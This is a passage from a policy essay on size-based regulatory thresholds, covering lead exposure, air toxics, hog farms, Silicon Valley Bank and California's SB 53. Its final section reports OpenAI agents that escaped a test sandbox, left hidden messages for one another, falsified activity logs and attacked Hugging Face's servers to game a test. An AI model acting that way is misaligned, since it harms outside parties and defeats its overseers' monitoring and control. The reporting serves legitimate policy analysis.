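| 10 to 20 | 1.9 points | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 points | 0.11 |

A child at 30 micrograms loses 6.9 points compared with a child at 2.4. A programme that lowers the child's level to 10 removes two thirds of the lead but prevents less than half of the loss. The remaining 3.9 points are lost at a level that doctors in the 1990s would have considered acceptable, or nearly so.

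A logarithmic equation always gives a steeper slope at low values, so the table alone is not proof that each added microgram does more harm in the low range. Lanphear and colleagues tested this by fitting separate straight lines to children with lower and higher lead levels. The slope was significantly steeper among children whose lead had never exceeded 7.5 micrograms than among the rest, but that group had only 103 children, 69 of them from one study in Rochester, New York. When the researchers divided the children at 10 micrograms instead, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

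Claire Ernhart, who had led one of the seven studies, objected in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (Ernhart, 2006) that her former collaborators had concentrated on the blood test taken closest to the IQ test because it had the strongest association with IQ. She said this association might reflect family circumstances that the adjustments had not captured. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* that the whole group, including Ernhart, had agreed in advance to use whichever measure predicted IQ best. Agreeing beforehand prevents researchers from picking a result they like, but the best-fitting measure may still exaggerate the effect a little. The other three measures gave losses of 4.4 to 6.2 points over their own ranges, so the general finding does not depend on the choice of measure, although the estimate for the least exposed children depends on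 it more.

The data also contained mistakes. Lanphear and colleagues explained in their 2019 *Erratum* that they had used the wrong IQ score for the Boston children and recorded the children's blood lead as 2 micrograms too high. EPA and other investigators concluded that correcting these errors changed the estimates only slightly.

Van Landingham, Fuller and Schoof (2020), three consultants at the firm Ramboll, raised a more serious challenge in *The effect of confounding variables in studies of lead exposure and IQ*. They reanalysed the same seven studies and allowed the effect of lead to vary with the mother's IQ, her education and the home environment. They concluded that these factors may exceed or hide the effect of lead below 5 micrograms. They also said that limitations in the data made their own predictions at low doses questionable. The exact curve at those doses is therefore uncertain,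 but their analysis does not show that the harm stops.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lowered its blood lead reference value further in 2021, from 5 to 3.5 micrograms, according to *Study: Even low lead exposure in early childhood tied to academic decline* in the trade magazine Contemporary Pediatrics. The article describes a study by George Wehby and colleagues that linked Iowa children's birth records, lead tests and school results, and found worse school results even at lead levels below the new value.

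### Hazards without a measured curve

Researchers could draw these curves because the harm was common and they could measure the dose. Di and colleagues had data on millions of deaths. Evidence about low doses still arrived late, partly because few children in the early lead studies had low levels. When American authorities set the limit at 10 micrograms in 1991, they knew of no level at which harm clearly stopped, but they had too few studies of children below 10 to say more. A limit often marks the lowest level that scientists have studied well, and people then mistake it for the level at which harm begins.

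A legal limit is not evidence that harm stops there, so a regulator who wants to treat everything below it as safe needs a separate reason. But the findings on particles and lead can't show how harm varies with the level of a hazard that nobody has measured in this way. Some hazards have a sharp threshold: a lump of uranium below the critical mass can't sustain a nuclear chain reaction, no matter how many such lumps a country has, as long as they are kept apart. The harm from others may be negligible over most of their range and rise steeply near the top.

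Nobody has a curve that relates training compute to harm. AI models also differ too much for one operation to represent a standard dose, and the harms that AI lawmakers fear most are single large events rather than millions of slightly shortened lives. The 13.6% and the 3.9 points are therefore no guide to how much risk lies below 10^26 FLOP. The claim that the risk there is close to zero also has no measured curve to support it.

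### The "major source" test and the right to leave it

The Clean Air Act also regulates hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and mercury, by the size of the source. A plant is a "major source" if it can emit at least 10 tons a year of any one of these pollutants or 25 tons of all of them combined. Major sources have to cut emissions as much as regulators consider achievable with available technology. Smaller plants are "area sources", and their controls are simpler and cheaper, according to the law firm Williams Mullen.

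The test covers the heaviest polluters but does not count the combined emissions of separate plants. Ten neighbouring factories that each emit 9 tons of the same pollutant release 90 tons in total, yet none is a major source. The test also applies the same 10-ton threshold to every listed pollutant, although some are far more toxic than others.

For decades the main argument has been over plants that start above the threshold and then fall below it. Under the "once in, always in" policy that EPA adopted in 1995, a plant that was a major source on its first important compliance date had to keep the stricter controls permanently, even if its emissions later dropped. The consultancy ALL4 says the policy was meant to prevent "backsliding", in which a plant cuts its emissions, escapes the rule and then raises them again.

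Suppose a plant emits 40 tons a year of one pollutant and the required equipment cuts this to 2 tons, well below the 10-ton threshold for a major source. If the plant can then reclassify as an area source, it could run the equipment less and let its emissions rise almost fivefold, to just under 10 tons, without becoming a major source again. The campaign statement *EPA Takes a Crucial Step Toward Closing a Dangerous Air Toxics Loophole* makes this argument, noting that the controls are often what brings a plant below the threshold.

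But permanent classification also has a drawback. A plant that emits 12 tons after installing its controls might be able to reach 9 by changing a solvent or a process. If the stricter rules apply whatever it does, it has no legal incentive to make the change. Allowing plants to leave the stricter rules gives this plant a reason to cut its emissions, but it also lets other plants increase theirs. The effect on total pollution depends on how many plants there are of each kind and whether other permits limit their emissions.

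American policy has changed repeatedly. EPA's *Guidance for Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* records that the agency withdrew the 1995 policy in January 2018, and in 2020 it wrote the right to reclassify into a formal rule. In September 2024 it partly reversed itself by requiring certain plants that had moved to the lower category to keep federally enforceable limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Finalizes ‘Once In, Always In’ Rule for Emission Sources* (2024). The requirement covered sources that account for 90% of the emissions of seven pollutants.

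Congress repealed that compromise less than a year later, on 20 June 2025, under the Congressional Review Act, which also bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it. Harvard EELP's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources* reports that EPA formally removed the 2024 text on 2 January 2026 and restored the 2020 rule. A plant can now leave the stricter regime once it has reduced both its actual and potential emissions below the threshold.

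### Livestock farms just below the regulated size

The major-source threshold is measured in tons of pollutant, so a plant has to cut its pollution to leave the category. The size threshold for livestock farms is measured in animals, a proxy for the manure that may reach rivers. In 2003 EPA tightened its Clean Water Act rules for large livestock operations, with a threshold of 2,500 head for hogs.

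Sneeringer and Key (2010), in *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*, asked whether farmers would respond to the regulations by staying small, whether by shrinking an existing farm, letting it grow more slowly or building a new one below the threshold.

The published version, *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011), uses a regression-discontinuity design to compare the numbers of farms on either side of the threshold. Without regulation, there should be about as many farms slightly below 2,500 head as slightly above it, because nothing about raising hogs changes suddenly at that number. A sudden drop in the number of farms at the threshold therefore suggests that farmers are avoiding the rules. Something else, such as a standard barn size, could also cause a drop, but the distribution was smooth before the 2003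 rules and had a sharp break at 2,500 head by 2007.

They estimated that, among potentially regulated farms near the threshold, 8% had avoided regulation by staying just below it. In some states the share reached 23%.

Most of the avoidance came from new farms that opened just below the threshold. This makes economic sense because a farmer who has already paid for a large barn loses money by leaving part of it empty, while one who is still planning can build a smaller barn. Inspectors would find this avoidance hard to notice, since a farm that was never above the threshold has no record of a larger size. It is visible only in the size distribution of all farms.

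Clustering doesn't by itself prove that pollution increased, because a farm that stays small also produces less, as in Kaplow's model. A farmer who keeps 2,499 hogs instead of 3,000 has about 17% fewer animals, so the farm pollutes more only if regulation would have cut pollution per hog by more than that. Sneeringer and Key measured the number of farms but did not measure water quality.

*Size-based regulation and water quality* (2025) matched records of Iowa hog farms with readings from water monitors and found that the 2003 rules reduced ammonia concentrations downstream of large farms by 6 to 8 percentage points. Farms that escaped the rules therefore probably polluted more per animal than they would have under regulation. The 6 to 8 points aren't directly comparable with the 17%, because a river also carries ammonia from other farms and from towns, which dilutes the effect of any change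 at one farm.

The comparison also leaves out how the market would respond. If people keep buying the same amount of pork, somebody else will raise the 501 hogs that the farmer gave up. If that happens on another farm below the threshold, total production stays the same and more of it is unregulated.

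## Banking: Silicon Valley Bank below the line for the strictest rules

Bank regulators also sort firms by size, measured by total assets, which are the loans, bonds and cash a bank holds. A bank pays for most of these with deposits, which customers can usually withdraw at once. When a large bank fails, the losses can spread to other banks and to businesses that depend on them, while a small bank's failure usually affects only its own customers and owners. Large banks also tend to be more complicated and can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more business.

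After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress set the main threshold at $50 billion. Banks above it had to meet "enhanced prudential standards". These included capital plans, stress tests, a risk committee and rules on liquidity (ready access to cash), according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2019).

### How Congress and the Federal Reserve raised the thresholds

In 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the main threshold to $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve, the central bank and main supervisor of large banking groups, could still apply the standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. In 2019 it sorted large banks into four categories based on their size, cross-border activity, short-term wholesale funding, non-bank assets and off-balance-sheet exposure (Federal Register, 2019). The table combines summaries by Mondaq and the law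 firm Cleary Gottlieb.

| Category | American banks in it |
|---|---|
| I | Banks that regulators consider systemically important worldwide |
| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in any of the last three measures |
| IV | Other banks with at least $100 billion in assets |

Silicon Valley Bank and its parent company had about $212 billion in assets when they failed, which put them in Category IV. American Banker's *Fed finishes overhaul of post-crisis supervisory regime* described this as the category with the greatest relief. The Federal Reserve later compared the bank's duties with those it would have had without the changes of 2018 and 2019:

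| Area | Duties in March 2023 | Duties without the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | Internal stress test every quarter; no standard minimum ratio | Internal test every month; full liquidity coverage and net stable funding ratios |
| Capital | Could ignore unrealised gains and losses on bonds | Had to count those on bonds available for sale; an extra leverage ratio |
| Stress tests | Federal Reserve test every two years, first due in 2024 | Federal Reserve test every year from 2020, plus two a year by the bank |
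| Failure planning | Plan for the bank | Plans for the bank and its parent |

The liquidity coverage ratio divides a bank's easily sold assets by the net cash that regulators expect it to lose in a 30-day crisis. The full rule requires at least 100%. The net stable funding ratio tests whether a bank's funding is likely to last a year.

Under the pre-2018 criteria, the full liquidity rule applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Silicon Valley Bank passed only the foreign threshold, in 2020, so its size alone would not have subjected it to the rule. The Federal Reserve concedes that the bank might have limited its foreign business to avoid the rule. In Kaplow's terms, this would have removed very little of the danger, because less than a tenth of the bank's revenue came from foreign clients and its later troubles were mostly domestic.

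### The failure of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life-science companies and their investors. When venture capital boomed, these companies put much of the money they raised into the bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of its review of April 2023, the bank's assets grew 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, while the industry's grew 29%. Because most of the money was in accounts that exceeded the deposit insurance limit, 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with an average of 41% at other large banks.

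The bank put much of this money into long-term mortgage bonds backed by the government. Default was unlikely, but existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise. The bonds the bank intended to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in rates would reduce their value by roughly 6%. Accounting rules let the bank carry these bonds at their original cost, which kept the losses off its balance sheet. Selling some of them would generally have forced it to recognise the losses on all of them.

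Interest rates rose sharply in 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, Silicon Valley Bank removed hedges that would have protected it, and when it breached its own limits on interest-rate risk, it changed the assumptions in its model. Venture funding also fell that year, and clients drew down their deposits to pay their bills.

On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Uninsured depositors took this as a sign of distress and withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March. The bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, which would have brought the total to about 85% of its deposits. California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of 10 March. By comparison, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion over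 16 days.

Two days later New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had $110 billion in assets. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) voted unanimously to recommend using emergency powers reserved for systemic risks. The Treasury Secretary agreed after consulting the President, and the FDIC protected all depositors at both banks. Both banks were below the $250 billion in assets at which the 2018 Act automatically applied the enhanced standards.

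### Whether the old rules would have prevented the failure

In its 2023 review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers. It also blamed supervisors who underestimated the bank's weaknesses and then acted too slowly, and the looser rules and supervisory policy that followed the 2018 Act. Debate over the rules mostly concerns the liquidity coverage ratio.

Federal Reserve staff estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's full liquidity coverage ratio was at a low of 73% in September 2022, 91% in December (a shortfall of about $8 billion) and 83% in February 2023 (a shortfall of about $14 billion). The Yale Program on Financial Stability used public accounts to estimate a ratio of 75% at the end of 2022, a shortfall of $18 billion, according to Finadium. The Federal Reserve had the bank's confidential reports, so its estimate is probably closer. By either estimate, the bank would have failed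 the full requirement. It would have passed the net stable funding ratio and a reduced liquidity coverage ratio, set at 70% of the full requirement, which was due to apply to it in late 2023.

A bank that met the full requirement could still have run out of cash. Russo (2023), the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, calculated that the bank would have needed a ratio of 200% to survive withdrawals of $142 billion in two days. He estimated that a 100% ratio would have reduced the risk of illiquidity by less than 1%. The Federal Reserve's figures broadly support the first claim, since they imply that the full rule required $80 billion to $90 billion of liquid assets, which would have left the bank more than $50 billion short.

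The Stanford economist Darrell Duffie says that more deposits left the bank in one day than regulators had expected to leave in a month. On the same figures, this holds for the $100 billion the bank expected to lose on 10 March but not for the $40 billion that left the day before.

Russo's calculation assumes the run happened as it did, but the old rules might have changed what came before it. The bank would have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter, so a figure of 73% in September 2022 would have put pressure on it to raise cash six months earlier. It might also have bought fewer long-term bonds. But an announcement in September could have frightened depositors too, and nobody can say whether an earlier run would have been milder.

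The old capital rule would probably have made less difference. Counting the $2.5 billion of losses on bonds available for sale would have reduced the bank's main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the 7% it needed to avoid restrictions on dividends and bonuses. Most of the bank's unrealised losses were on bonds it intended to keep, and the old rule did not count those either. According to a later review described in The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, the total unrealised losses exceeded the bank's capital.

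RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Federal Reserve as saying that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. The American Action Forum, a think tank, rejects the emphasis on the 2018 reform and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's rate rises. Those explain why the bonds lost value, but other banks faced the same rates and survived.

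### What supervisors could already do

Supervisors had grounds to act under the rules that did apply. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test, which the Federal Reserve later called a breach of regulation. At the time, supervisors accepted that the shortfall was "operational" and did not demand an immediate remedy. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank collapsed before they delivered it. As at West, Texas, existing rules covered some of the danger, but nobody enforced them firmly.

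Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's current vice chair for supervision, commissioned a second review from the consultancy Starling Advisory Group and announced its preliminary conclusions on 18 September (Bowman 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their delay partly to a culture in which staff thought it safer to act only when certain. It did not attribute the delay to the 2018 changes, which contradicts part of the earlier review.

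The Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren has objected to Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, who was vice chair for supervision when the Federal Reserve loosened its rules. The 2023 review also has limits. Staff wrote it in under seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that they had the benefit of hindsight.

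Even if Starling is right about the delay in 2022, the higher thresholds may have caused harm earlier. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which postponed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. In that time the bank tripled in size. The hours scheduled for supervising it fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. About eight people supervised it until 2021, when a team of 20 took over. The new team hesitated to downgrade a bank that colleagues had recently rated satisfactory.

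Rosengren and Comati (2026), of MIT, argue that Silicon Valley Bank's risk problems were long-standing and that American supervisors act forcefully when losses appear rather than when a bank first takes the risk. If so, a lower threshold would have brought in a larger supervisory team sooner without ensuring that it used its powers.

Silicon Valley Bank would probably not have survived the run of March 2023 even under the stricter rules that did not apply to it, but those rules would have given the bank and its supervisors more reasons to act in the preceding years. How much that would have helped is uncertain. The Federal Reserve warns that it is difficult to separate the effects of management, rules, supervision and the economy from a single event.

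### What total assets did not measure

Two banks with the same assets can have very different depositors. veridelisi's *Dissecting Depositor Flight* summarises an FDIC study that found top depositors held 39% of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, 62% at Signature and 50% at First Republic, another bank that failed that spring. Supervisors of smaller banks often relied on the ratio of "core" deposits to assets. This ratio made Silicon Valley Bank's funding look stable because it included large uninsured accounts that customers could empty at any time.

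Concentrated depositors can also leave quickly. Each of the three banks lost at least a fifth of its deposits in a single day. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review partly blamed social media for the speed of the run at Silicon Valley Bank. Consultants working on the Starling review found that 96% of the social media discussion came after failure was inevitable, although this does not rule out a role for private messages among investors and the companies they funded.

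A bank's total assets are also a poor guide to which other banks its failure will endanger. First Republic lost over $100 billion in deposits after Silicon Valley Bank failed, despite the emergency measures, and the FDIC estimated that First Republic's collapse would cost the insurance fund about $13 billion, according to Bankrate. Depositors have reason to leave a bank when they see another with similar weaknesses fail. This is risk by combination, which a regulator cannot find by comparing each bank's assets with a threshold. Revenue and spending tests for AI companies also measure firm size, so they could miss the same kind of risk.

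Long transition periods also left the bank exempt from some rules after it had rapidly grown past their thresholds. It crossed the $100 billion threshold in June 2021, but its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024. It crossed a separate threshold for wholesale funding in December 2022, and the reduced liquidity rule would have applied ten months later. The bank failed before either requirement took effect.

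### The thresholds in 2026

American Banker's *Former Fed officials* reports that after the bank failures, former Federal Reserve governors Daniel Tarullo and Jeremy Stein, with several co-authors, proposed applying the full liquidity coverage ratio to smaller banks.

Regulators have mostly moved toward raising thresholds. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its governance standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* calculates that this would reduce the number of organisations covered from 31 to five, although the agency could still apply the standards to a smaller bank it considered especially risky.

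In March 2026 regulators proposed rules that would lower the main capital requirement for Category III and IV banks by 5.2% in aggregate, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 review, cast the only vote against them at the Federal Reserve. The package would also require certain large banks to count unrealised gains and losses on some securities, filling one gap that the failure exposed, according to EIN Presswire's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*.

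The asset thresholds may rise too. In October 2026, Bowman said the Federal Reserve would consider updating them for inflation and economic growth and then adjusting them every five years, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Her reason is that fixed amounts stop reflecting the policy judgements behind them, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* still described the five-year adjustment as under consideration.

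Indexing a threshold would spare banks that reach it only because the whole economy has grown. Silicon Valley Bank's assets, however, had grown about nine times as fast as the industry's, and an indexed threshold would have delayed its stricter duties further.

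## California's 10^26 line and the Hugging Face attack

Silicon Valley Bank escaped the strictest rules because its balance sheet was too small. OpenAI, by contrast, is the sort of large developer that California's legislature had in mind when it passed SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models. Yet when OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into another company's servers in July 2026, state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

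### Who has to report what under SB 53

SB 53 uses training compute to select developers and revenue to decide how much they have to do. A further test, based mainly on harm, determines which events they must report to the state.

The act calls a model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold a frontier model. According to the text AGORA reproduces, the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and other major changes the developer makes. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only the main run, but California's method makes it harder to avoid the law by dividing training into stages.

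The act probably does not cover a firm that modifies somebody else's model, because it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A developer qualifies as soon as it starts such a training run, so the act can apply to unreleased models.

Frontier developers above the $500 million revenue threshold count as "large" and have more duties.

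| Duty | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
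| Publish a report when it releases a model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, with a yearly review |
| Civil penalty for breaking these rules | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

A smaller frontier developer therefore has to report a critical safety incident, but the act sets no penalty if it fails to.

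The incident reports and risk summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised, combined summary each year. Even if OpenAI had been required to report its agents' attack, the public might have learned very little from the report.

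The three-monthly summaries, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lists among developers' duties, are relevant to the events of July because they cover models that a company uses internally. The legislature had considered the danger that such a model will get round human oversight, and it requires the company's safety framework to address it. But the summaries are of risk assessments, which describe what a developer believes could happen, and the state also needs to know about incidents that have occurred.

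### The attack of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills on its own systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, summarises what OpenAI and outside investigators found. The agents exploited a software flaw to get internet access they were not supposed to have. They left secret messages for one another on a message board, falsified parts of their activity logs, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

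"OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Accounts of the motive differ slightly. Mission Local describes the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored (METR, August 2026, "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration"). The reporting duty does not depend on motive, so the disagreement does not affect whether OpenAI had to inform the state.

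METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore much better evidence about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, says it remains an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

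### Why the attack was not reportable

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the state assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident, each with its own conditions.

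| Kind of incident | Conditions | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | The right kind of conduct, but too little known harm |
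| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception, and showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The attack closely fits the definition of catastrophic risk in every respect except size. The definition lists three types of conduct, and OpenAI's agents engaged in two of them: a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, and evasion of the developer's control. But the definition also requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which the attack did not cause. A collapse in the victim's share price would not have counted toward the $1 billion, because the act does not treat lost equity value as property damage.

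The part about deceiving the developer is the hardest to apply because it requires no death, injury or damage. Agents that falsify their activity logs appear to be deceiving the company that monitors them. Press accounts tend to leave this out. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes reportable incidents as those involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", and Mission Local describes them as incidents that happen outside an evaluation. But the act excludes only deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had set up a test of hacking, not deceit.

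So the answer depends on whether the agents' deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a matter of judgement under the act. The state could have argued that it did, because hundreds of agents jointly escaped supervision and attacked a real company. OpenAI could have replied that the agents were pursuing a good test result and did limited damage. The Office's conclusion implies that it did not think the risk had risen enough, but another official could reasonably have decided otherwise.

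The evidence suggests that the law's definition of an incident is to blame, not the 10^26 threshold, although critics of AI laws have concentrated on compute. The Office's spokesperson attributed the decision to the type of incident, not the size of the model. In a September order, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for improvements to the law, including a wider list of reportable incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reports.

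At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's "thresholds" when the law passed. It is unclear which thresholds she meant. Mission Local takes her to mean the level of threat that requires an incident report, but companies do not normally meet a threshold for incidents, so she may have meant the size tests. Even if so, she was describing September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. She added that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

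The revenue test did not exempt OpenAI from reporting either. OpenAI earns far more than $500 million a year, and frontier developers of every size must report incidents anyway.

The compute threshold could still exclude the next attack from mandatory reporting. If similar agents ran on a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, as some of Anthropic's Claude models may have been, the act would only "encourage" the developer to report the attack. A wider definition of incidents would require developers to report more accidents with frontier models, but reporting the same accidents with smaller models would remain voluntary.

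Newsom's office defends the law as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the act's yearly review covers only three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The state's technology department must recommend changes to those definitions. The act creates no equivalent duty for the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the one that failed in July.

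The act uses a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident to determine which employees get whistleblower protection. Under that definition, an incident can involve a general model of any size, and theft of a model's weights counts if it causes property damage. Neither definition covers a developer's loss of control over a model if no one is killed or injured.

A safety regulator most needs to hear about such near misses, because they reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. These include unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems, and the takeover of a German website by OpenAI's agents in May. Mission Local reports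 that SB 53 did not cover those cases either. The Office's first yearly summary could therefore show few incidents. EPA's accident histories had the same defect, because chemical plants reported only accidents involving listed substances.

### SB 1047 and the case for a narrower law

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to assess whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits, and have a "kill switch" for shutting models down. It would also have clarified developers' liability for harm. Wiener now argues that the attack on Hugging Face "would have been covered by SB 1047", because the bill gave the state several ways to intervene. A former OpenAI employee who spoke to Mission Local estimated that the bill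 would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years.

SB 1047 would not have covered more models, however. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a newly trained model had to pass both a compute threshold and a cost threshold of $100 million. By Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate, 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so a model just above SB 53's threshold could have cost too little to be covered by SB 1047. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the cost test would exempt larger training runs as computing gets cheaper.

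SB 1047's compute threshold was more flexible. A state agency could have set it from 2027, whereas under SB 53 officials can only recommend a change to the legislature. The earlier bill also had a separate provision for firms that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model. But its main advantage in a case like OpenAI's was that it would have required audits and shutdown plans before anything went wrong, regardless of how much harm an incident caused.

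They might have made a difference. An auditor with a legal mandate would have had more power to ask about OpenAI's safeguards than investigators who needed the company's permission. But a yearly audit could easily miss a problem that develops over a few weeks, and a kill switch is useful only if somebody decides to use it. OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May, and Calvin accuses it of having "continued business as usual".

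In his veto message for SB 1047, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, Newsom agreed that safety protocols were necessary but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also feared that the bill would hold back useful innovation at large companies. He then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis of SB 53. An Assembly analysis of SB 53 called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as "very light-touch".

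The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, as complaining that SB 53 would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". Eight of California's members of Congress had used the word "hypothetical" about SB 1047 a year earlier. An autonomous cyberattack on an outside company has now happened, so this objection is much weaker for hacking and loss of control. It still has some force for mass deaths, which both bills were chiefly meant to prevent and which have not occurred.

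A better argument for keeping the reporting duty narrow is that software companies have security incidents all the time, and an office that received a report of every one would struggle to find those that matter. But SB 53 sorts incidents mainly by the damage they do. A law could reasonably exempt an ordinary data breach that involves no loss of control over a model and still require a report when hundreds of agents escape, however little damage they do.

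Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they do not regret it. Khanna would prefer a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he regards as the cause of the attack. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, but on 24 August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the surviving law made tougher.

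### The state's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom's September order led to a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts and published it on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency's account. The report's recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

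The report proposes a longer list of reportable incidents and a shorter deadline for reporting them. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

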